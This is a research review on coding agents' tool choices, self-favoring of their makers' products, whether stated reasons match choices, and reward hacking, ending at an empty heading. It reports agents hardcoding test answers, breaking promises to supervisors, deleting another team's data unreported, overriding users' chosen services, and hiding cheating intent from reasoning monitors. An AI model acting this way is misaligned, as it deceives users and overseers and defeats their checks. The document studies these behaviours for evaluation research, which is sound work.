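Both agents clearly knew both products. When asked for the best feature-flag platform in the Next.js project, Codex picked Statsig, while Claude Code picked PostHog and ranked Statsig fourth. When either agent mentioned its own maker's product, it picked that product about 65% of the time. Claude Code never picked Statsig when it mentioned it, and Codex picked Bun in 18% of its mentions.

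Comparing only Claude Code and Codex can't show which of them is unusual, but Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 can serve as rough controls because they have no known tie to OpenAI or Anthropic. In Ong and Vikati's test for distillation, Statsig appeared in 17% to 24% of these two models' feature-flag answers and Bun in three or four of their ten runtime answers. Compared with those rates, Codex's rate for Statsig (27%) is ordinary, and Claude Code is unusual in never picking it. For Bun, Claude Code's rate (63%) looks high and Codex's (13%) looks low.

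This comparison is weak, however, because that test used only questions on which Claude Code and Codex had disagreed. Ong and Vikati's July report also gives Codex's rate for Bun as 2%, which doesn't match the 4 of 30 in the March table. Even the March figures for Bun have a wide margin of error because each agent gave only 30 answers.

### Did the models know who owned what?

News coverage of the two purchases can't explain the agents' picks, because both models' training data ended before the purchases were announced. Opus 4.6, the model in Claude Code, has a training cutoff of August 2025, more than three months before Anthropic announced that it was buying Bun. OpenAI lists a knowledge cutoff of August 31, 2025 for GPT-5.3-Codex, two days before the Statsig announcement. For the same reason, Claude Code is unlikely to have avoided Statsig because a competitor owned it.

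Several other explanations survive:

- The companies had ties before the purchases. Claude Code already ran on Bun, and OpenAI was a Statsig customer. Opus 4.6 may have come across Bun often in its post-training exercises without anyone intending to promote it.
- Codex seems to have searched the web. Its printed answers list sources, including Statsig's own documentation and price list, while Claude Code's list none. Codex could have picked up Statsig's sales arguments this way, or even learned who owned it.
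- Some of the questions suited one product. One prompt asked which JavaScript runtime to use and whether there was "something faster than what we have", and speed is Bun's main selling point. Claude Code recommended Bun. Codex advised staying with Node.js, because Vercel still labeled its Bun support as a beta version. Either answer is reasonable.
- Post-training may have continued after the purchases, and it could have rewarded the maker's product, deliberately or by accident.

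Researchers could easily narrow this list by asking Sonnet 4.5 the runtime questions, because Anthropic released that model before it bought Bun. If Sonnet 4.5 picks Bun about as often as Opus 4.6 does, the purchase probably made no difference.

### Which company's model should an application use?

The largest gap in any of these studies concerns the makers' main product, language models. In July, Ong and Vikati asked three agents which company's model an application should use. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5, picked Anthropic in all 60 of its answers, 30 in English and 30 in Chinese.

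Kimi and GLM never picked their own makers in English. Kimi most often picked Anthropic (57% of answers), while GLM most often picked OpenAI (54%) and picked Anthropic 19% of the time. If these two serve as controls, Claude Code picked Anthropic 62 percentage points more often than their average of 38%. VIBench's largest score was 39, but that is an average over 20 tasks and isn't comparable with the result of a single question about language models.

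In Chinese, neither Kimi nor GLM was noticeably self-favoring by the definition used here, because each recommended its maker about as often as the other model recommended that company. Kimi picked its maker, Moonshot, in 57% of answers, and GLM picked Moonshot in 52%. GLM picked its own maker, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), in 48%, and Kimi picked Zhipu in 53%. Both models recommended DeepSeek more often than either Moonshot or Zhipu.

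Claude Code's result could come from its harness. Ong and Vikati couldn't see the agents' system prompts, and they write that Claude Code's answers read as if it had already assumed Claude. In early 2026, developers extracted and published copies of Claude Code's system prompt that included an instruction to use the latest Claude models by default when building AI applications. If the July version still had that instruction, it could account for all 60 answers.

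Claude may also pick Anthropic because it suits the user, since someone who uses Claude Code probably already has an Anthropic account. But the same reasoning should have led Kimi to recommend Moonshot in English, and it never did. Running Sonnet 5 in a harness with no such instruction would help to separate the instruction's effect from the model's own preference. If Claude still picked Anthropic every time, the model would be the more likely source.

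### Dots and the easiest place to publish

OpenAI's agent Dots shows even more clearly how a product's design shapes an agent's choices. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, describes Dots as an assistant that runs on the GPT-6 Astra model and works around the clock on its own cloud computer. Coding is only part of its job, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* also lists scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements.

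The lean towards OpenAI's own platform that Amplifying (2026) reported also appears in its October 6 comparison, in which Dots and another agent, Muse, received the same request for an application. Dots published its version through ChatGPT Sites. Muse built applications that ran locally, then tried to make them public through tunnels, which connect a program on a private machine to the internet. In Amplifying's tests, Muse never finished making them publicly accessible.

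ChatGPT Sites is a built-in service for creating and publishing websites. A user only has to ask ChatGPT for a website and describe it, according to OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites*. An agent with a publishing service already attached has a good reason to use it, even if its only aim is to deliver a working application. Without one, an agent can run into difficulties, as Muse did. The lean towards OpenAI therefore probably reflects a decision by the product's designers and reveals little about the model's disposition. A fairer test would be to connect Dots to an outside host that is just as easy to use and see whether Dots still picks ChatGPT Sites.

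Why an agent chooses its maker's platform may not matter much to other hosting companies. Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) quotes Vercel as reporting in April that coding agents started more than 30% of its deployments. A host that gets that large a share of its deployments from agents could lose a lot of business if they publish to their makers' platforms instead.

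### Replacing a service the user already chose

In all the cases so far, the user had left the choice open. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of seven models, also included tasks with code that already used a particular company's service. As Catal and colleagues note, models sometimes replaced that service with another company's when the user hadn't asked for a change. Across a range of programming tasks, the models mostly preferred services from Google and Amazon.

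Suppose a user asks a model to fix a bug in a program that stores its files with Microsoft. If the corrected program stores them with Google instead, the user needs a Google account and has to move the existing files. Until then, the program may not work at all.

Overriding a user's choice is stronger evidence of a preference for the maker's products than filling a gap, because the model has more reasons not to do it. In an empty project, even a slight preference for Google can decide which service the model picks. In the Microsoft program, the existing code, the request and the user's convenience are all reasons to keep the current service. A model that switches anyway must have either a strong preference for Google or a poor grasp of what the user wants.

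Overriding users still isn't proof of an objective. A model that rewrites a whole file may default to the version most common in its training data, without aiming to promote it. Zhang and colleagues' results fit that explanation quite well, since models from different makers preferred the same two vendors. The study also didn't test whether models favored their own makers, so it can't show that they overrode users for their makers' benefit.

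VIBench's test with a ready-made first file is the nearest thing to a newer check. When the models continued the same job, they kept a competitor's service almost as often as their own maker's, so most of their moves away from the competitor's service would probably have happened with any vendor. But nobody seems to have repeated the original experiment with current coding agents, which can change many files before a user looks at any of them.

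### What the makers' own rules say

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules against this kind of favouritism. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, allows Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm that its own conduct might cause Anthropic. Beyond that, it tells Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when informing or advising people, and to be as candid about Anthropic's products as about anyone else's.

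OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its late-2025 version forbids the assistant from pursuing goals beyond those that follow from its instructions and the Spec. Generating revenue or upselling for OpenAI is one example it gives of a forbidden goal.

Neither document stops a model from recommending its maker's product when that is the best answer, so a single pick of Bun or Statsig breaks no rule. Claude Code picked Anthropic 60 times, while two unaffiliated models often preferred other companies. If Claude Code's picks came from the model, they are harder to reconcile with the constitution. If they came from a line in the system prompt, Anthropic gave the model an instruction that fits poorly with the standard it published.

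The rules are good evidence of what the companies say they want, but weaker evidence of how the models behave, because training can produce habits that nobody intended. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec, yet two of its models scored differently when Catal and colleagues counted only OpenAI's own services and left out Microsoft's. GPT-5.4's agentic score was +2.3, which is indistinguishable from zero, while GPT-5.4 Mini's was +15.0.

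### Is self-favoring an objective?

Catal and colleagues write that they measured what models choose, not why, and they draw no conclusions about intent. They add that their results don't even show that a model's tie to its vendor causes its picks. Two of the four tests for an objective can still be applied to their data: looking across unrelated tasks and blocking the usual route.

The first of these is some evidence that a model is steering towards its maker. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Google for a wide range of jobs, as we would expect of an agent trying to bring Google business. But a model trained on a lot of Google's code and documentation would also favour Google in every category. The controls can't rule this out, because their makers trained them on different data.

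One version of VIBench gives a clearer result by leaving the model's own maker off the list of suitable services. The prompt still allows unlisted services that fit the task, so a model could still favour its maker without breaking an instruction. Across the four models tested, the maker's share fell from 26.3% to 0.7% in the direct test and from 34.9% to 0.7% in the agentic one.

The order of the list mattered too. As agents, the same models gave their makers 67.3% of picks when the maker came first on the list and 30.2% when it came last. If an agent were trying to increase its maker's revenue, the order should have affected its picks much less, and it should have picked something outside the list at least occasionally. These models seem to have a habit that is easy to interrupt. They may also have treated the list as a stronger instruction than it was, so the result doesn't exclude a weak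 objective that gives way to anything resembling an instruction. The result is also limited evidence about newer models, such as the GPT-6 Astra that runs Dots.

The other two tests, changing the consequences of a pick and attaching a drawback to it, need new experiments. Ownership is convenient to vary because it affects who profits from a tool but not how well the tool works. Researchers could ask Claude Code the runtime questions in some projects with a note that Anthropic has sold Bun and in others with a note that Bun has moved offices. If only the note about the sale made Claude Code pick Bun less often, that would be the first good evidence that Anthropic's interests guide the choice. If Claude Code picked Bun equally often with both notes, it probably picks Bun for some other reason, such as speed or familiarity.

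## Do agents' stated reasons match their choices?

Agents usually explain their picks, but relying on those explanations instead of running an experiment is risky. For example, Claude Code recommended Bun as a faster JavaScript runtime, but in the same answer, which Ong reproduced, it wrote that "the actual Next.js server still runs on Node under the hood". By the agent's own account, Bun would speed up installing packages and development work, but not the running application.

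An agent's stated reason can also be a good argument for its choice without having caused that choice. Anyone who knows the tools can judge the argument, but it takes an experiment to test whether that reason led the agent to choose as it did.

### Recommending one language and using another

In a third experiment, Twist and colleagues tested whether their eight pre-2025 models' recommendations matched their choices. They asked each model three times to "list, in order" the best Python libraries for five starter projects and the best languages for five others, and averaged the ranks. They then compared these rankings with what the model had used in its code in the first two experiments.

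Their measure was Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of items in two lists. A pair is concordant if both lists put the same item ahead, and discordant if they disagree. The result runs from 1 for identical lists to −1 for reversed ones. The version they used, tau-b, allows for ties:

τb = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁) × (C + D + T₂))

C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the first list, and T₂ is the number tied only in the second.

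Ties affect the correlation between a model's recommendations and its choices because it uses few of the languages it recommends. For a fast web server, GPT-4o-mini ranked twelve languages, with Go first, JavaScript third and Python eighth. Its code used JavaScript in 73% of responses, Python in 28% and Go in 2%. It used none of the other nine, so they tie for last place. Comparing the two rankings gives 22 concordant pairs, 8 discordant pairs and 36 ties. Tau-b is about 0.31, which is positive even though the model almost never used the language it ranked first.

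For languages, none of the 40 combinations of model and project showed a statistically significant correlation between the model's ranking and its actual use. For libraries, nine of 40 did, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.73. A nonsignificant result doesn't always mean that a model's ranking and choices disagree. All eight models ranked SQLAlchemy first for a database project and used it in at least 99% of responses, yet none of those correlations was significant. When a model uses only one library, ranking it first is weak evidence of agreement, because a random ranking of ten libraries would also put it first one time in ten.

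The language a model ranked first was also the one it used most in only 7 of the 40 language cases. For the low-latency trading platform, seven models ranked C++ first and one ranked Rust first. Seven of the eight then wrote mostly Python, and the other wrote mostly Java.

This isn't necessarily a contradiction, since a programmer might recommend C++ for a finished trading platform and still sketch the first version in Python. But a follow-up test suggests that the models often didn't consider which language to use unless the prompt raised it. Twist and colleagues told two of the models to think through the choice of language, double-check it, or list the best languages before writing any code. The top-ranked language then became the most used in 23 of 30 cases, compared with 3 of 10 for the same models without those instructions.

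### Newer evidence of the same gap

Current agents often reason before they write code, so they may follow their own recommendations more closely. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them, but *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found a similar gap in security. It tested leading coding agents on projects that already contained insecure code. All of them carried the flaws into new code, yet they identified the vulnerabilities they had introduced in 69.9% of later reviews of their own work. Like the older models, these agents could often give the better answer when asked directly but didn't apply it while writing code.

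The size of such a gap depends partly on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between pairs, then compared each ranking with the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation was about 0.2 when it had to choose every time. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the ranking questions, because this removed weak preferences.

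When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. So few firm choices remained that the rankings meant little. A repeat of the tool experiment should therefore let agents say that two libraries are equally good. Otherwise, an agent forced to rank two nearly equal libraries could use the one it ranked second and seem to contradict its stated preference.

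### What mentions rule out

The tools that agents name but don't pick are also informative. Ong and Vikati divide these into alternatives, which the agent recommends as a second choice, and plain mentions, which it doesn't recommend. In the February survey, Claude Code never picked Redux or Netlify, but it named Netlify as an alternative 67 times and Redux only twice. It treated Netlify as a reasonable choice but rarely recommended Redux, which had 23 plain mentions.

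A model that mentions a product knows it exists. This rules out simple ignorance of Redux, and of Statsig, which Claude Code named in 21 feature-flag answers but never picked. The model could still have poor information about a product. In one pair of answers, Claude Code gave Statsig's free allowance as 500 million events a month, while Codex gave it as 2 million. Unless the agents were counting different things, at least one figure was wrong or out of date.

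Claude Code's reasons in that answer don't explain its ranking well either. It put PostHog first, citing its combination of feature flags, testing and analytics, its support for Next.js, and a free allowance of 1 million events. It ranked Statsig fourth, though it listed much the same strengths and a free allowance 500 times larger. One of the few differences was that PostHog records user sessions, which may explain the ranking, but the developer hadn't asked for that feature.

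The usual explanations other than ignorance remain possible. The agent may have judged the product a worse fit for the project, perhaps based on facts it didn't write down. Training, the harness or the project may have favored a competitor, or the product may not have served the agent's objective.

The absence of a mention is weaker evidence. Amplifying found that Redux never appeared in Fable 5's answers about managing application data, although it had appeared in older Claude models' answers. Fable 5 had likely encountered Redux in training, and there was probably just no reason to mention it in these answers.

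Armature's study contains more extreme cases. According to Pinggy, PayPal had 139 mentions and no picks, and LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, had 194 mentions and four picks. Pinggy mostly describes the mentions as names the agents brought up, but in one place it writes that Netlify's 152 mentions were "in the prompt". If the count includes names supplied by the simulated developer, it is weaker evidence of what the agents knew.

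### Notes that name a replacement

Custom builds have become more common in newer Claude models, and the models often give a reason for them and a plan for replacing them. In Amplifying's survey of Fable 5, the model named a product that the developer could switch to later for 53 of 163 custom builds (33%). It named Redis for all 16 custom caches, Celery or BullMQ for five of six job queues, and Sentry for 11 of 25 error-monitoring systems. It named no replacement for custom forms and styling.

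The notes make the custom builds look less like a rejection of the products. According to the note on the Python project's cache, for example, the developer could swap in Redis "when multiple workers exist".

But a model could repeat such advice from programming guides without comparing the options, and the agreement among all 16 notes on one product doesn't show whether it compared them. To test this, researchers could run the same request in a project that already has several workers. If Fable 5 still writes an in-memory cache and recommends Redis for "later", the condition in its note didn't guide the choice.

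Amplifying calls these builds deferred sales, but its survey ended when the agent finished its answer, so it doesn't show how many developers later switch. A cache that works well enough may stay in place for years, and a later agent may extend it instead of replacing it.

### "An account and API keys only you can create"

Fable 5 said it wrote its own login system in the React project instead of using Supabase to avoid needing an API key, a secret code that lets an application use an outside service. Amplifying concludes that "signup friction alone cost the pick", but its only evidence is this one response.

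Other picks in the same survey count against that simple explanation. Stripe also requires an account and keys, yet it got all 21 payment picks, and Supabase itself got six of the 44 login picks. An agent can write the code for a service and leave a placeholder for the key, as Claude Code did in a Stripe example from the February survey.

The explanation could still be right in a narrower form, in which missing keys matter only when building is a realistic option. An agent can write a basic login system in minutes, but a developer can't easily write a replacement for Stripe. Missing keys might also matter more to an agent that tests its work, because it can't test a Supabase login without a working account.

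The obvious experiment is to repeat the task with the keys already supplied. But if the project contains only Supabase keys, the agent may reasonably conclude that the developer wants Supabase. A better version would supply working keys for four competing login services. A comparison group would get a file that names the same four services but leaves the keys blank. These are the results to expect if a single explanation is correct:

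| What the project contains | Missing keys were the obstacle | Seeing product names changes the pick | The agent prefers its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No login services named | Custom build | Custom build | Custom build |
| Four services named, keys blank | Custom build | Outside service | Custom build |
| Four services named, working keys | Outside service | Outside service | Custom build |

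Researchers should also record what the agent writes when it has the keys. If it still builds the login system but now explains that it wanted to avoid new dependencies, its first explanation would look like an argument it produced to fit its choice. Everything else, including network access and permissions, has to stay the same so that researchers can attribute any change to the keys.

*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* offers a useful model for writing the tasks. Its plan is to use only requests for which a suitable library exists, and to have colleagues check that the wording doesn't hint at building or adopting. The plan doesn't include supplying keys, so someone would have to add that condition.

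### Can researchers trust written reasoning?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning looks more revealing than an explanation written afterwards, because it can influence the choice. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the answer.

A common test is to plant an influence and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may differ.

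Training can also make reasoning less informative, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks in which it sometimes cheated, and penalized it when another model spotted plans to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide its intent but kept cheating. Someone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated how much the model's behavior had improved. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against putting strong training pressure on models' written reasoning.

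The same thing could happen with tool choices. If a company penalized a model for writing that it preferred the company's own products, the model might stop writing this but keep picking them. So if a model's reasoning never mentions its maker's interests, that is only weak evidence that they play no part in its choices. A mention of them deserves more attention, although it may have had no effect on the choice.

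Researchers can test whether a particular sentence matters by changing it. They could stop the agent after it has written that Supabase needs keys, delete that sentence, and let it continue. If it builds the login system just as often, the sentence probably wasn't necessary to the choice. This is a weaker test than supplying the keys, because the missing keys could influence the agent even if it doesn't mention them.

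An agent may also give no reason for a choice because it never reports the choice. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* notes that an agent can install a package without mentioning it in its reply. The study will measure how completely and accurately Claude Code and Codex report the libraries they add. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares the instructions a supervisor would give based on the agent's report alone with those the supervisor would give once the missing facts are restored. Until such measurements are routine, researchers should identify the agent's choices from the code and use its report only for its reasons.

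### Turning a reason into a test

A stated reason is most useful as a hypothesis. It usually names a circumstance, and researchers can change that circumstance and see whether the pick changes too:

| Stated reason | What to change | Expected result if the reason is right |
|---|---|---|
| PostHog has a generous free allowance | Show the agent a price list with no free allowance | Fewer PostHog picks |
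| Mailgun's free plan keeps data for only one day | Show the agent a page that gives 30 days | More Mailgun picks |

The Mailgun example comes from Armature's study, in which agents often chose Postmark, a competitor, after reading about Mailgun's one-day limit. Tests that alter a web page work best with agents that look things up. Pinggy reports that Codex searched the web in 94% of Armature's sessions and Claude Code in about 30%, so many of Claude Code's reasons probably came from memory.

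Testing a stated reason is especially important when it could support either choice. Armature's agents sometimes rejected Supabase because it bundled too many features, while Fable 5 recommended PostHog because it combined several products. Both judgments may be correct for their projects. But if an agent can cite bundling for or against a product, knowing that it considers bundling won't help predict its next pick.

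Some reasons cite things that researchers can't easily change. In the February survey, Claude Code justified choosing Stripe partly by calling it "the standard for SaaS apps" (applications that customers rent online). Researchers can't make Stripe unpopular for one run, but they could describe an invented payment service as the standard and see whether the agent adopts it. If the agent refuses, it might only be because it didn't believe the description.

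## Do choices about how to work reveal more than choices of library?

Vitest and Jest both run a JavaScript project's tests, and most users would be happy with either, so even a consistent preference for Vitest reveals little about an agent's objectives. How the agent responds to a failing test can reveal more. It might fix the code, report that the test itself is wrong, or write code that passes the test without doing what the user wanted.

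### How agents search, edit and test

During one task, a coding agent makes dozens of small decisions about how to work. It can search a project by keyword or read whole files, change a few lines or rewrite everything, and write tests before the fix, after it, or never. Researchers study these decisions in trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's reasoning and actions.

Rombaut reviews several trajectory studies. Ceka and colleagues (2025) followed five agents as they repaired real bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. In some runs the agent explored the project at length, in others it went almost straight to a fix, and in others it worked from tests. Early testing correlated with success but may not have caused it. When Chen and colleagues (2026) used prompts to add or remove testing, success rates changed by at most 2.6 percentage points. An agent that always writes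 tests may therefore be repeating a routine that does little to help it fix the bug. However, Chen and colleagues used a minimal harness, and tests may matter more in one that makes the agent act on test results.

Majgaonkar and colleagues (2026) found that failed attempts were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) found that agents' actions didn't match their written thoughts in 0.5% to 4.8% of steps, and that these mismatches were strongly associated with failure. Rombaut warns that both studies ran different agents on different models. For example, Majgaonkar and colleagues compared OpenHands running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Prometheus running DeepSeek-V3, so a difference in method could come from either the model or the harness.

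The harness determines some of these choices. In Mini-SWE-Agent, for example, the model has to search and edit with shell commands, whatever it would prefer. Aider uses different edit formats for different models, and training is one likely reason that models need different formats. OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1 recommends a patch format that the company had trained the model on extensively. A model that keeps producing patches in a format like that when the harness expects another is showing a habit from training, and the format doesn't change the code the user gets.

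### Doing more than the user asked

Other choices of method do affect the user, such as whether the agent stays within the task. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts and uses a language model to label them. The most common label is overeagerness, at 43.4%. Only 6.0% of the reports involve reward hacking, or satisfying a check without doing the intended work. The reports are unverified, and users probably notice an unwanted change sooner than a rigged test, so these shares don't show how often each problem occurs.

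Overeagerness is also hard to interpret. An agent that reorganizes a folder while fixing a typo could be trying to please the user, trying to satisfy a grader that rewarded thoroughness in training, or following a routine. Clarifying questions are just as ambiguous. An agent might ask because it cares about the answer or because training rewarded asking.

### When passing and helping conflict

Reward hacking is more informative because it occurs where two possible aims, helping the user and passing the tests, lead to different code. Suppose a user wants a function that converts times between time zones, and the project tests it on three examples. An agent could write code that recognizes those three examples and returns the expected answers. The function would pass the tests but be useless to the user. An agent that understood the request and aimed to help wouldn't do this, whereas an agent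 that aimed to pass the tests might. On most tasks the two aims lead to the same code, so an ordinary success doesn't show which aim the agent has.

Agents do take such shortcuts. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reports that agents write the expected answers into their code, sometimes while citing an instruction not to do so. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to MIRI, 72% of the reward-hacking episodes included a written justification, and Thaman suggests that models often treat the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

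If a model thinks a shortcut is legitimate, taking it may reflect a misunderstanding rather than a different aim. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) tested this with chess. The prompt told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess", and only a win scored a point. A strong chess program was available on the machine, and Astra used it in all 20 games. When Hoang replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", Astra used the program in one game out of ten and lost the other nine.

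The scoring hadn't changed, so Astra gave up points it could easily have won. That counts against the idea that it was pursuing the score above everything else, at least in this game. Hoang had tried 41 versions of the prompt to find wordings that worked, but the ten games were a fresh test of the chosen version. A commenter, Brendan Long, objected that users can't try every wording in advance and need an agent that understands the first one. That is a fair complaint about Astra's reliability, but a model can misjudge an ambiguous request without having a different aim.

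Models are less likely to misunderstand explicit rules. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed the forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. That warning would give even a model trying only to maximize its score a reason to stop, so the drop doesn't show that the models were obeying the rule. Four models cheated more when told not to, but each had only 23 runs per prompt, so some of those increases could be due to chance.

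The remaining 8.5% is harder to explain as confusion. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen similar behavior in its own cybersecurity tests. The Decoder describes cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway, and Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions to them. These models evidently understood the rules, but that doesn't tell us whether they broke them to score better or because training had taught them to finish tasks.

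### Gray Swan's count of cheating

The broadest recent comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts three kinds of behavior as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a cache that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

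| Model | Maker | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact place among the leading models is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between 4.1% and 50.9%. Models from the same maker also differ widely, with Google's ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

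Cheating rates from different organizations aren't comparable, because the organizations define and detect cheating differently. AISI counts an action as cheating if the model leaves the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. Gray Swan's definition, as Faisal describes it, also covers reaching a goal in a self-defeating way, even if no written rule prohibits it. AISI uses a language model to review the records and treats its rates as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks so that a program can detect when a model takes one, without needing a judge.

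The US standards agency NIST (2025) argues that a test's validity depends on whether the model violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended. That is the right standard for judging whether a score is valid, but someone studying objectives also needs to know why the model cheated, which a cheating rate doesn't show.

### Does the model side with the grader or the user?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested one possible reason directly. The team, from the evaluation company Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader here is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. The experiment had five steps:

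1. They took four checkpoints, or saved versions, from successive stages of the reinforcement learning that built the capabilities of OpenAI's o3. None had gone through safety training.
2. They chose three matters of coding style with no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks.
3. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers. In one set, the grader rewards double quotes while users prefer single quotes, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how models behave, so a model couldn't simply imitate them.
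4. They trained one copy of the checkpoint on each set.
5. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used double quotes.

If p₁ is the share of answers with double quotes from the copy that believes the grader wants them, and p₂ is the share from the copy that believes users want them, the result is the difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

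A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over users', and a negative gap means the reverse. If the model always uses double quotes out of habit, the gap is zero. Measuring the gap in log-odds keeps it from shrinking just because a model already uses one style nearly all the time.

The two parties have to want opposite things because, in the team's early trials, a model that learned only the grader's preference often assumed that everyone else shared it. It could then have adopted the style to please users. The team also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models sometimes recognized such a prompt as a test and chose the answer they thought would look good.

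To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already favored the grader, and the training may not have fully reversed that.

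Across 14 sets of tasks, the o3 checkpoints sided with the grader more and more as training went on, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention the grader, the gap between the two changed comparatively little. The checkpoints becoming more sensitive to anyone's preferences therefore can't explain the trend.

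The team then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish the task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
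|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the late checkpoint was taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task, its odds of breaking a promise were about 68 times as high as when it was taught that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, they were about twice as high. The late-checkpoint copy taught to expect a reward for finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, close to the rate before it was given any documents, so the largest change came from the copy taught to expect a reward for honesty. Sensitivity to what the grader rewards could therefore make the model more honest or less honest.

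Changing the belief shifted the late checkpoint's behavior in the direction that would earn more reward. We would expect this from an agent with an objective, but not from one with a fixed habit. This is much stronger evidence that a model steers towards a grader's approval than any count of shortcuts would be.

However, this evidence comes from unreleased versions of an older model, and OpenAI's later training may have weakened the tendency. The experiment can't show whether the model wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. It also doesn't show that every model that cheats is seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues compared the original versions of two models with versions trained to reward-hack. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

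### The same design for tool choice

This design makes trivial choices informative, so it would work for Vitest and Jest as well as for quotation marks. Researchers would train one copy of a model on documents in which graders reward Vitest and users prefer Jest, and a second copy on the reverse. Both copies would then add tests to the same empty projects, with no tool named in the request. If only one thing guided the choice, these would be the results:

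| What guides the choice | Copy taught that graders reward Vitest and users want Jest | Copy taught that graders reward Jest and users want Vitest |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's approval | Vitest | Jest |
| The user's wishes | Jest | Vitest |
| A habit of using Vitest | Vitest | Vitest |

Both sets of documents would have to name the two tools equally often, because Blankenstein and colleagues found that extra exposure alone can change what a model picks. Researchers should also check that the agent can still recall the documents during a coding task, since recall was poor in some of Højmark and colleagues' tests. Otherwise, an agent that failed to recall the grader's preference would look like one that recalled it but ignored it.

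To study self-favoring, researchers could replace the grader with the model's maker. One copy of the model would learn that its maker earns money from hosting service A and that users are better off with service B. The other copy would learn the reverse. A third party with no power over the model would provide a baseline. Højmark and colleagues used fictional European laws for this purpose.

The main obstacle is access. Outsiders can train copies of a model with downloadable weights, but they would need the maker's help to do the same with a closed model such as Claude.

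### Copying a teammate's shortcut

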